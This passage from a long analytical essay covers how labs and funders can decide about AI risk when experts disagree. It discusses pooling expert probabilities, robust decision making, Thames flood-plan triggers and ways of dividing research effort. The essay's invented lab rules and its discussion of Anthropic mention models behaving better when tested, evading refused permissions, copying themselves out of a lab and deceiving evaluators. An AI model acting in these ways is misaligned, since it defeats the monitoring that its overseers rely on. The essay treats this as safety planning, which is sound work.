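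The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both camps agree that some finding doubles the odds of dangerous goals. The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the lab pools the figures before or after updating on the finding. The weighted average gives 47% if the lab pools first and 38% if it pools afterwards. The two results differ because the lab hasn't updated the experts' weights. The worried experts had more reason to expect the finding, so the lab should now give them more weight. If it raises their weight by the right amount, it gets 47% either way.

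*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. It considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. In the lab's case, if one of the two camps is right and the lab doesn't know which, the rules of probability give a weighted average: the chance that the sceptics are right times 1%, plus the chance that the worried experts are right times 60%. Averaging the losses that each camp expects gives the same answer. For "layered safeguards" these losses were 10.3 and 28, which average 19.15 with equal weights. Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts say and however large the possible loss.

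The weighted average seems the better choice for this dispute. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have good records and have already taken one another's arguments into account. The camps here start from incompatible views of what a language model is, and the sceptics have no record that would justify letting a very low figure override everyone else's. But the weighted average also has a bias. If two camps have equal weight and one says 60%, the average is at least 30% whatever the other says, so one alarmed group can be enough to make a lab adopt safeguards.

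Neither formula works when the experts have separate evidence for the same answer. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches the same answer with 96% confidence. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence slightly, but the colleague's agreement is further evidence for the dosage and should raise it.

### Experts who share their sources

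Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached their views independently. Christensen imagines that 117 people reject a claim and only four accept it. If the 117 reached their view independently, the four should probably reconsider, but they have far less reason to if 116 of the 117 simply trusted the remaining one. Kelly cites a real example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Their teachers had presumably influenced them, so the number of students on each side is little additional evidence about which side is right.

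AI systems provide a more extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers that used the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

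Kauk thinks the 241 models probably did not reach their agreement independently, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Models released from March 2026 onwards also agreed more closely than older ones, possibly because they share more training data. Kauk leaves open the possibility that models are beginning to understand their own capabilities, since the more expensive ones gave somewhat higher figures, but the study cannot show this. If the models are not independent, a lab that consulted several chatbots might get the same opinion several times and mistake it for a consensus.

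The choice of average also matters with real survey answers. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The survey asked about extinction, not one model's goals, but if these were the pooled figures in the invented example, the median would lead to "tests only" and the mean to "layered safeguards".

A lab could reduce the problem of shared sources by weighing each argument once, on its merits, however many experts repeat it. Koçak and colleagues sorted the podcast guests' reasoning about existential risk into 70 causal stories. Twelve pessimistic guests relied on the same story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists relied on another, in which there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

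Koçak and colleagues also compared individual guests, including Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. The researchers found seven points of conflict, five of which depend on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

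A lab could put its own probability on that question, which would be more informative than averaging LeCun's conclusion with Yampolskiy's. But it would then have to judge the arguments itself, and many outsiders use averages because they can't judge them.

### Choosing the experts

A lab has to decide whose opinions to include before it can average them. Elga explains why the camps will not agree on this. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but thinks she was wrong in most of their arguments about related questions, such as souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion as often as she is, and doesn't count her as a peer. If Ann set these related questions aside, she would have little left to judge Beth by.

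Field's survey found that opinions about AI come in similar clusters. Sceptics may discount the worried experts' view of goals because they think those experts are also wrong about planning, forecasts and the ease of switching a system off. The worried experts can do the same to the sceptics, so each camp can accept the equal weight view and barely change its opinion.

An outsider has no such history with either camp but still has to choose a panel. People who train models, cognitive scientists and specialists in catastrophic risk all have some claim to a place on it, and they are likely to give different answers. Whoever picks the panel may therefore in effect be making the decision. Three sceptics for every worried expert give an average of about 16%, which selects "layered safeguards", while four give about 13%, which selects "tests only".

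Past accuracy would be the best guide, but Christensen notes that real controversies lack the track records that make the restaurant case so clear. A lab can fix its criteria for choosing experts before it knows what the candidates think, then check whether another reasonable panel would change the result. In the example, the choice is fairly robust, since the weighted average favors "layered safeguards" whenever the worried camp's weight is between about 23% and 83%.

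### Probabilities without a record

Averaging the camps' figures may not be justified at all. Without base rates, "1%" and "60%" are only degrees of confidence, and their average, "30.5%", is no better founded than they are. An average always lies between the opinions that go into it, so it is wrong when the truth lies outside them, as it does for Kelly's pair who misread their evidence.

However, a lab that refuses to name a probability still relies on an assumption about it when choosing what to do. If the lab accepts the losses in the table and wants to keep its expected loss low, choosing "tests only" makes sense only if the chance of dangerous goals is below about 14%. The lab only needs to know whether the probability is below 14%, above 50% or somewhere in between, and even uncertain opinions may be good enough for that. When they aren't, as with these two camps, the average reflects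 how much the lab trusts each side.

### What one number hides

Ord dislikes summing up a broad forecast in one number, because people hear it as a narrow one. The midpoint of Kokotajlo's forecast was about four years away, but "four years" sounds like "between three and five". An average of the two camps is more misleading still. A figure of 30.5% sounds as if experts consider the model moderately risky, when half of them think it is almost certainly safe and the other half think it is probably dangerous. The distribution has two peaks, and the average falls in the empty space between them. (The 17% average in the 2026 Delphi study likewise included people who rejected the premise of the question.)

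For a single release this makes no difference to the expected losses, but over several it matters a great deal. Suppose a lab plans to release ten models, and each camp applies its own figure to every model separately. If all the experts agreed on 30.5%, the chance that none of the ten had dangerous goals would be 0.695 to the power of ten, or less than 3%. With the camps at 1% and 60%, that chance is about 45%, because if the sceptics are right, very likely none will have dangerous goals. A lab that plans all ten releases around the 30.5% average will therefore greatly underestimate that chance.

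The two peaks also affect how fast the lab should change its mind. If the lab established that the first model was harmless, it should trust the sceptics more, and its probability for the next model should fall from 30.5% to 18%. After a second harmless model it would be about 9%, low enough for the lab to choose "tests only". Experts who had all settled firmly on 30.5% would have no such reason to change their estimate. The lab should update this way only if it can tell that a model is harmless. Both camps expect the model to behave well, so good behaviour alone is no reason to trust the sceptics more.

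## Choosing measures that work whichever side is right

A lab that averages expert opinions has to decide whose opinions count, and a slightly different panel can change the result. The lab could instead look for an option that turns out tolerably well whether the sceptics or the worried experts are right, without assigning a probability to either view. Water suppliers and flood engineers already work this way, because they have to build for a climate nobody can forecast precisely.

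### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, developed a method for such choices called **robust decision making**. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which analysts agree on a forecast and then pick the best plan for it. The usual approach works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast and do nothing, or they trust it and adopt a plan that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

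The decision-makers first list their options, their goals and the things they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to calculate how each option would do under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. For each set, they can work out every option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option. Next they look for conditions shared by the cases where the favoured option fails. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again, and compare the added protection with its cost. A robust option does reasonably well against the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is seldom the best.

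One early user was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet rising demand by pumping 75% more groundwater and using seven times as much recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND later tested it in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about factors such as rainfall, the price of imported water and the agency's success in expanding recycling. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

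Most of these failures were caused by a combination of three of the six uncertain factors that RAND examined: at least 10% less rain, a drop of at least 3% in the rain that soaks down to underground stores, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water. These three factors led to high costs only when they occurred together. The agency now knew what to guard against, although nobody had estimated how likely this combination was.

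RAND then tested some changes to the plan. In one, the agency would keep the same plan but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap passed a set size. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included some early work on recycling and storing water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agency's readiness to change course rather than from doing more at the start.

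The plan's 120 failures do not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts did not claim the cases were equally likely. Lempert and colleagues are also reporting on their own method, and they measure its success in simulated cases, not by what later happened to the region's water.

The method can also identify the one assumption that a dispute depends on. After September 11, 2001, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress debated whether to renew the promise. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office thought renewal would cost taxpayers money, both assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that renewal would save money under almost any other assumption about these payments, and Congress renewed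 the programme.

### Testing the example

A lab can test its own choice the same way, by asking what it would have to believe to prefer another option. The table below shows the figures from the worked example along with each option's largest regret.

| Option | Regret if the model lacks lasting goals | Regret if it has dangerous ones | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0 | 75 | 75 |
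| Layered safeguards | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Hold back | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A common rule for choosing a robust option is to minimise the largest regret, which here selects "layered safeguards". The worst-case rule selected "hold back" because it is based on losses rather than regrets, and those losses include the 25 that the lab would lose with a dangerous model whatever it did. Neither rule uses probabilities.

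The least certain figure in the example is the loss of 40 for "layered safeguards" with a dangerous model, because it depends on how well the safeguards work against something they have never been used against. If the true loss is 45, the largest regret for "layered safeguards" is 20, and it is still the best choice. At 50, its largest regret is 25, the same as for "hold back", and above 50 "hold back" is the better choice.

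Suppose the 40 consists of 10 for the safeguards themselves and 30 for harm that gets past them. The safeguards then prevent 70% of the 100 units of harm that the model would otherwise do. "Hold back" is the better choice once more than 40 units get through. That happens if the safeguards prevent less than 60% of the harm, or if they prevent 90% but the harm without them would exceed 400 units. A lab that fears an enormous catastrophe therefore can't justify a release just by showing that its safeguards usually work.

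The choice is less sensitive to the cost of the safeguards, which could double to 20 before "hold back" became an equally good option. So this lab should put more effort into measuring what gets past its safeguards than into estimating their cost.

Like the water agency, the lab could also repair its plan. It could promise to withdraw the model if certain warning signs appear. Suppose this adds 2 to the lab's losses whether or not the model is dangerous, and halves the harm that gets past the safeguards. The losses become 12 with a harmless model and 27 with a dangerous one, and the largest regret falls from 15 to 12. But this works only if the signs appear before the harm does. If a dangerous model can hide them, the promise adds 2 to the losses without reducing the harm, and the largest regret rises to 17.

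### The Thames flood plan

Planners call a plan with such built-in changes an **adaptive pathway**. It sets out measures to take now, options to keep open for later, **signposts** to monitor, and **triggers**, the signpost values at which someone has to act. A well-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the flood plan for London and the Thames estuary. The Environment Agency first published it in 2012.

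London relies on river walls and on the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river. The agency closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to come over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, it will have to close them more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the gates less reliable.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years, lists ten signposts, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the main triggers, with heights in metres above a national reference level. An "extreme water level" here is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

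| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 m and let higher tides through |
| The extreme water level at Southend, near the sea, passes 5.24 m | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| The extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the defences downstream by another 1 to 1.5 m |

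The work has to be complete before the water reaches these levels, so the agency must decide much earlier. In *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) explain that planners set the decision date by estimating when a signpost will reach its trigger, then subtracting the time needed to design and build the response and a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. The agency expects the present barrier to stop giving the required protection around 2070, so it intends to choose a replacement or upgrade by 2040.

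The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier. They range from improving the existing one to building a new one downstream with locks for ships, and four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The agency can leave the choice open, but until it chooses, it needs the right to the land for every option, and land along the estuary is in high demand.

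The plan has already changed. The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 mm a year since 1911, but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the future barrier from 2050 to 2040. The required heights stayed the same. The triggers can change too. Ramsbottom and Reeder, for example, had assumed that the barrier could cope with 70 closures a year. Landowners and other partners told the agency they were unsure who was responsible for what, so the new version names who must deliver each result.

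In some ways the Thames is an easy case. Engineers agree on how to measure a tide, the sea doesn't behave differently when someone measures it, and the agency can allow thirty years to get from a decision to a working barrier. A lab may have only months between one model and a much more capable one.

### The case for resilience

Some writers on AI policy similarly recommend that society as a whole favour **resilience**, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over measures that make sense under only one forecast.

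In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, think people can keep control of it without drastic measures, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. But they do not ask policymakers to rely on this view, because they think the rival camps differ too much in their assumptions and standards of evidence for research to bring them together. They look instead for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies are wrong.

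"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether the two camps can compromise, because some measures that help if one side is right do harm if the other is. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, the restriction reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on the same model and its flaws. Publishing models openly helps people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it might also release a system that nobody can control.

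Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of "no regret" policies. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skills, for example through research on AI risks and more technical experts in government. The third deals with harm more directly, through early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They list open models and greater competition separately because these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend both, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

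That last recommendation fits badly with their own principle. Publishing a model is irreversible, so a government that changes course can only affect later models. "No regret" is also a slight exaggeration, since even a useful programme takes money and staff from something else.

In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI may justify extraordinary limits on what companies can release. They say such limits would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and they prefer to strengthen the likely targets. They cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools have long worked on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders know their own systems better than attackers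 do. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They also recognise that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, several agencies and many private organisations to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. This need for coordination is a serious weakness, because even a robust policy protects no one if nobody carries it out.

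In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A government that expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage may take dangerous risks to avoid coming second. Their "Rideout" strategy for the United States would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country avoids disaster whatever course the technology takes. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

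A related argument supports cooperation between rival powers. No government can be sure that it would keep a lead in AI or win a war, and one that believes it is losing might do something desperate. Systems useful only for defence, and methods for checking each other's weapons, would make both sides safer whichever is ahead.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are adding AI agents to such systems, and agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. These "normal AI accidents" don't require a model to have lasting goals, so a lab's safeguards can be useful even if the sceptics are right.

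The worked example leaves out ordinary accidents. If they add 8 to the losses from "tests only" and 2 to those from "layered safeguards", whether or not the model has dangerous goals, the sceptics' expected losses become 9 and 12.3. They still prefer "tests only", but by 3.3 units instead of 9.3. "Layered safeguards" now becomes the better option when the probability of dangerous goals exceeds about 6%, down from about 14%. A worried lab that wants to persuade sceptical colleagues may therefore do better to include ordinary accidents in the comparison than to argue about goals.

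These authors disagree about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, Frelinger and Mueller are preparing for a race to AGI, and Jackson focuses on outcomes between abundance and catastrophe. Their agreement on resilience is some evidence that it is useful whichever of them is right, but their views are not fully independent. Frelinger, Mueller and Jackson all write for RAND, and Jackson uses accident scenarios from earlier work with Frelinger. Resilience also includes many different measures, from protecting hospital computers to countering weapons, and a lab can support all of them and still not know whether to release its next model.

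### From the method to a lab's rules

A lab can start with the safeguards that both camps have reason to want. Requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes a live database protects the database from both misunderstood requests and hostile plans. Backups, records of what agents do, and permissions that expire when a task ends also help in both cases. Better security for a model's weights protects the lab from thieves even if the model is harmless. The camps will disagree more about measures that help only against hidden goals, such as training a model a second time by a different method, and the lab has to justify those separately.

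It then needs signposts and triggers. The ones below are invented, to show the form that such rules could take.

| Observation | Action | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop fewer than 65% of the attacks that the lab's own testers stage | Suspend agents' riskiest permissions until the figure recovers | Head of security |
| An agent finds a way around a refused permission | Remove the affected tools from all agents and investigate | Engineer on duty |
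| The model behaves better when it can tell that it is in a test | Stop using good test results as evidence for release | Safety committee |
| Filters block more than 1% of legitimate requests | Narrow the filters and repeat the staged attacks | Product manager |

The first trigger is at 65% because, in the example, "hold back" becomes the better choice below 60% and the lab needs time to respond. This is the same precaution as choosing a new barrier decades before the old one fails. The trigger relies on the staged attacks being a fair guide to the harm a dangerous model would do, which they may not be. The fourth rule allows the lab to relax, which sceptics will reasonably want from a plan meant to suit both camps.

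The person who has to act also needs the authority to act, and ideally shouldn't lose a bonus for delaying a release. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contain internal triggers, and describes firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. This now overstates Anthropic's commitment, because the company's July 2026 policy leaves some pauses to its judgement at the time.

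Mengesha mainly criticizes labs for planning alone and treating each type of danger separately. No lab has an explicit procedure for a model that copies itself out of the company's computers but cannot improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. The lab, its cloud provider and the government might not discuss their responses until such a crisis had begun. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and governments would file "if-then" plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if the conditions in their plan were met and they did nothing.

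An organisation might still file an impressive plan that it has neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Labs also benefit from vague triggers, because these leave them free to respond to competitors. People soon stop heeding a trigger that gives false alarms, but if it is too lax, damage builds up unnoticed. Mengesha thinks regular drills would show which plans work, and that even a partial registry would be better than improvising.

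A funder can take the same approach by paying first for work that both camps would use, such as incident databases, better monitoring and independent tests of safeguards. It could also tie its grants to results, for instance by agreeing beforehand which result would double a programme's budget and which would end it.

### Weaknesses of robust choices

In the example, "layered safeguards" is never the best option, whichever camp is right, so someone with good reason to trust one camp should follow that camp. Robust choices are for people who lack such a reason. The losses from their caution add up, since a lab that releases ten harmless models under these safeguards loses 100 units.

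The largest-regret rule also has a more technical defect: an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the lab could also lend the model to outside researchers for a year. The lab would lose 40 if the model is harmless, because of the long delay, but only 5 if it is dangerous, because what the researchers learned would make up for most of the loss. The smallest possible loss with a dangerous model is now 5 instead of 25, so the largest regret for "layered safeguards" rises from 15 to 35. The largest regret is still 25 for "hold back" and is 40 for the new option. The lab therefore switches from "layered safeguards" to "hold back" because of an option it rejects. A lab whose result changes in this way should use the rule only to compare options and decide on other grounds.

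Which option looks robust can also depend on the range of probabilities the analyst tests, much as an average depends on the choice of panel. Between the two camps' probabilities of 1% and 60%, "layered safeguards" has the lowest expected loss in about three fifths of the range. Over the full range from 0% to 100%, "hold back" does best in half and "layered safeguards" in little more than a third.

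A test also can't reveal a problem that nobody put into it. The water agency's first plan looked sound until someone added climate change to the test. The two columns of the lab's table leave out a model that is safe alone but dangerous in a large group of copies, and a model that someone steals and strips of its safeguards. Regular reviews help if the missing danger develops slowly, as it does on the Thames, but they help little if it arrives all at once.

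A safeguard may also weaken while everything else in the plan stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. In the example, safeguards that prevent 70% of the harm from this year's model might prevent only 55% from next year's, and "hold back" would then be the better choice under the same rule. The lab would have to repeat its staged attacks on every new model before release, using testers at least as inventive as the model.

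## Dividing money and staff among the rival views

A lab has to choose one way to release a model, but a funder can pay for several research programmes at once. It could support some work that assumes models have dangerous lasting goals and some that assumes they don't. Philosophers of science have studied when a scientific community should divide its researchers this way. Their answer depends partly on how likely each view is to be true, and partly on how much one more researcher adds to a programme that already has many.

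### Division of labour in science

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they have still not found the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

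Labs and funders can divide money and staff among rival views without anyone having to change their mind. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that someone who cares about the community's success may have reason to work on the theory they think less likely. A researcher could suspect that language models are bags of heuristics and still look for hidden goals, because many colleagues are already studying heuristics.

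In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists' calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, which turned out to be right. Stubborn minorities are often wrong. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up, and Kitcher thinks chemistry was no worse off for that.

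A community can also agree too soon. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes computer models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists choose between treatments with unknown success rates. Each uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then learns from their own results and their colleagues'. Sometimes the better treatment does badly at first by chance. If all the scientists see those early results, they all drop the treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups whose members shared fewer results were slower to agree but more often right. Other researchers have since questioned how generally this holds.

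Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method could not reliably detect the kind that causes ulcers. Doctors treated ulcers as an acid problem for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most of them.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. The episode is therefore poor evidence that scientists share too much, but it does show that a field can have almost nobody working on what proves to be the main cause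 of a disease.

Wu and O'Connor doubt that anyone should try to preserve disagreement by making scientists more stubborn or keeping them apart. They think one of the more promising methods is for funding bodies to coordinate what scientists work on. They also stress that time spent on an inferior theory is lost, so the disagreement should last only long enough to test the alternatives properly.

### A hundred researchers

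Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers and has two programmes to choose from, exactly one of which is on the right track. The funder estimates a 60% chance that it is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second. The wrong programme will achieve nothing, and the right one will succeed with probability *n*/(*n* + 20), where *n* is the number of researchers working on it. Its chance of success is therefore 50% with 20 researchers and about 83% with 100.

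| Researchers on first / second programme | Chance of success if the first is right | Chance of success if the second is right | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 57 / 43 | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| 50 / 50 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The 57/43 split is the best available. To find it, the funder moves researchers across until one more person would add the same amount to either programme, which happens when

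0.6 × 20/(*n* + 20)² = 0.4 × 20/(120 − *n*)².

This gives *n* ≈ 57.

Splitting works here because of diminishing returns. The hundredth researcher on the first programme adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while the first researcher on an empty second programme adds 1.9. With these numbers, putting everyone on the first programme would make sense only if the funder were more than 97% sure of it.

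The exact split matters much less than having one. An even division lowers the funder's chance of success by less than half a percentage point, and it makes that chance the same whichever programme is right. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work on investment, makes a similar case for dividing money equally when someone is very, and about equally, unsure of every option. The aim there is the best worst-case result.

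A funder can therefore tolerate rough probabilities better than a lab can. Suppose the first programme is useful if models lack lasting goals, and the second is useful if models have dangerous lasting goals. When a lab averaged the two camps' opinions, its choice changed when the number of sceptics per worried expert rose from three to four. For the funder, the same change reduces the second programme from 22 researchers to 19.

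The stakes can matter more than the probabilities. At the 30.5% average, the funder would put 36 people on the second programme if success were equally valuable whether or not models have dangerous goals, and 75 if success were ten times as valuable when they do.

Some research doesn't have diminishing returns, because a programme may need expensive equipment, or a team large enough to cover several specialities, before it produces results. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly at first, speed up once enough people have joined, and then level off. A community large enough to staff two such methods fully should divide between them, but if one method alone would absorb everybody, the community should back the more promising one. In the example, if neither programme could achieve anything with fewer than 60 people, the 57/43 split would waste the work of all 100.

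For methods whose returns diminish from the start, Kitcher gives an exact condition. If method *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*kn*)), then dividing *N* people is best when

ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The condition is easier to meet when the workforce is large or the methods have similar prospects. A small funder has more reason to concentrate on one method. In the worked example, a funder with only ten researchers should put them all on one programme once it is about 69% sure of that programme.

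Researchers might spread out across programmes without a funder's help. Kitcher imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, which is easier on a less crowded programme. In the example, they would split 64 to 36, giving a 71% overall chance of success, almost as good as the best split. But such models tend to treat science as a community that governs itself. *The division of cognitive labor* (2018), a later paper with the same title as Kitcher's, notes that critics fault them for leaving out how science is funded. Most researchers can't join a less crowded programme unless somebody pays them to.

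### Many deployments, or one

The economist Charles Manski has a different argument for dividing, which doesn't depend on diminishing returns or probabilities. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a disease called x-pox that will infect a whole community and kill anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment would save either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the people would be certain to save half of them. Manski thinks a reasonable person could choose either. The case for dividing is much stronger if a second wave of infections is coming, because by then the agency in charge will have seen which treatment works.

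For a choice between a familiar option and an uncertain one, Manski works out the division that minimises the largest regret:

share given to the uncertain option = (best possible result − known result) / (best possible result − worst possible result).

A lab could use this if it had many similar deployments to decide on, say requests from a hundred hospitals. "Hold back" has a known loss of 25, while "tests only" could lead to a loss of anything from 0 to 100. The share for "tests only" is therefore 25/100, so the lab would release the model to a quarter of the hospitals and hold it back from the rest. If the model is harmless, the lab has needlessly held back three quarters of the deployments, a regret of 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. If the model is dangerous, the regret is also 18.75, from 0.25 × (100 − 25).

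That is better than the largest regret of 25 for holding back everywhere or 75 for releasing everywhere, but worse than the 15 for "layered safeguards", which protects every deployment a little. The lab could reduce its largest regret to 12.5 by using layered safeguards for five sixths of the deployments and holding back the other sixth.

None of this helps someone who wants the lowest expected loss, because the expected loss of a mixture is the average of its parts and can never be lower than that of the best part. Manski (2025) observes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that investors who maximise expected utility diversify only if they are sufficiently risk-averse and returns are sufficiently uncertain. A lab that trusts its probabilities should therefore treat all the hospitals alike, unless it expects to learn something from treating them differently. A funder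 with the same attitude should still divide its researchers among the views, because adding more researchers to any one view brings diminishing returns.

A lab deciding on a single release can't divide it this way, because it can't publish just a quarter of a model's weights. Dividing also fails when harm spreads beyond where it starts. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, where a government could regulate some factories strictly and others loosely, but all of them would share the same climate. Likewise, if a dangerous model could do the full 100 units of harm from one hospital's computers, keeping it out of the other 99 hospitals wouldn't reduce the harm. The arithmetic above assumes that a quarter of the deployments would do a quarter of the harm, which is plausible for bad medical advice but not for a model that copies itself.

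### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out an early portfolio of safety research. The company did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

| Scenario | What is true | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with misuse and social disruption |
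| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train models |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that others can help stop development |

Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was. It focused mainly on the intermediate ones, where it expected safety research to make the most difference. That makes sense because a portfolio should favour cases where the money changes the outcome, and in the optimistic scenario catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. The company also said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

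Interpretability research had two purposes in Anthropic's portfolio. The company called this attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks "a big, risky bet" and hoped it would lead to a way of checking models for unsafe features. Anthropic also expected that its other research might produce models that passed even very hard tests, which could mean either that the safety problem was easy or that the models were deceiving everyone. Interpretability seemed to be the only realistic way to tell. If the bet failed, Anthropic would lose both a safety method and its best way of telling whether the models were deceptive.

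Anthropic argued that it needed to build leading models to study them, and it recognised that this might speed up the release of dangerous technology. Building such models is useful in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios but adds to the danger in the pessimistic one. In this respect Anthropic's portfolio differs from an investor's, because buying bonds does not make shares more likely to crash.

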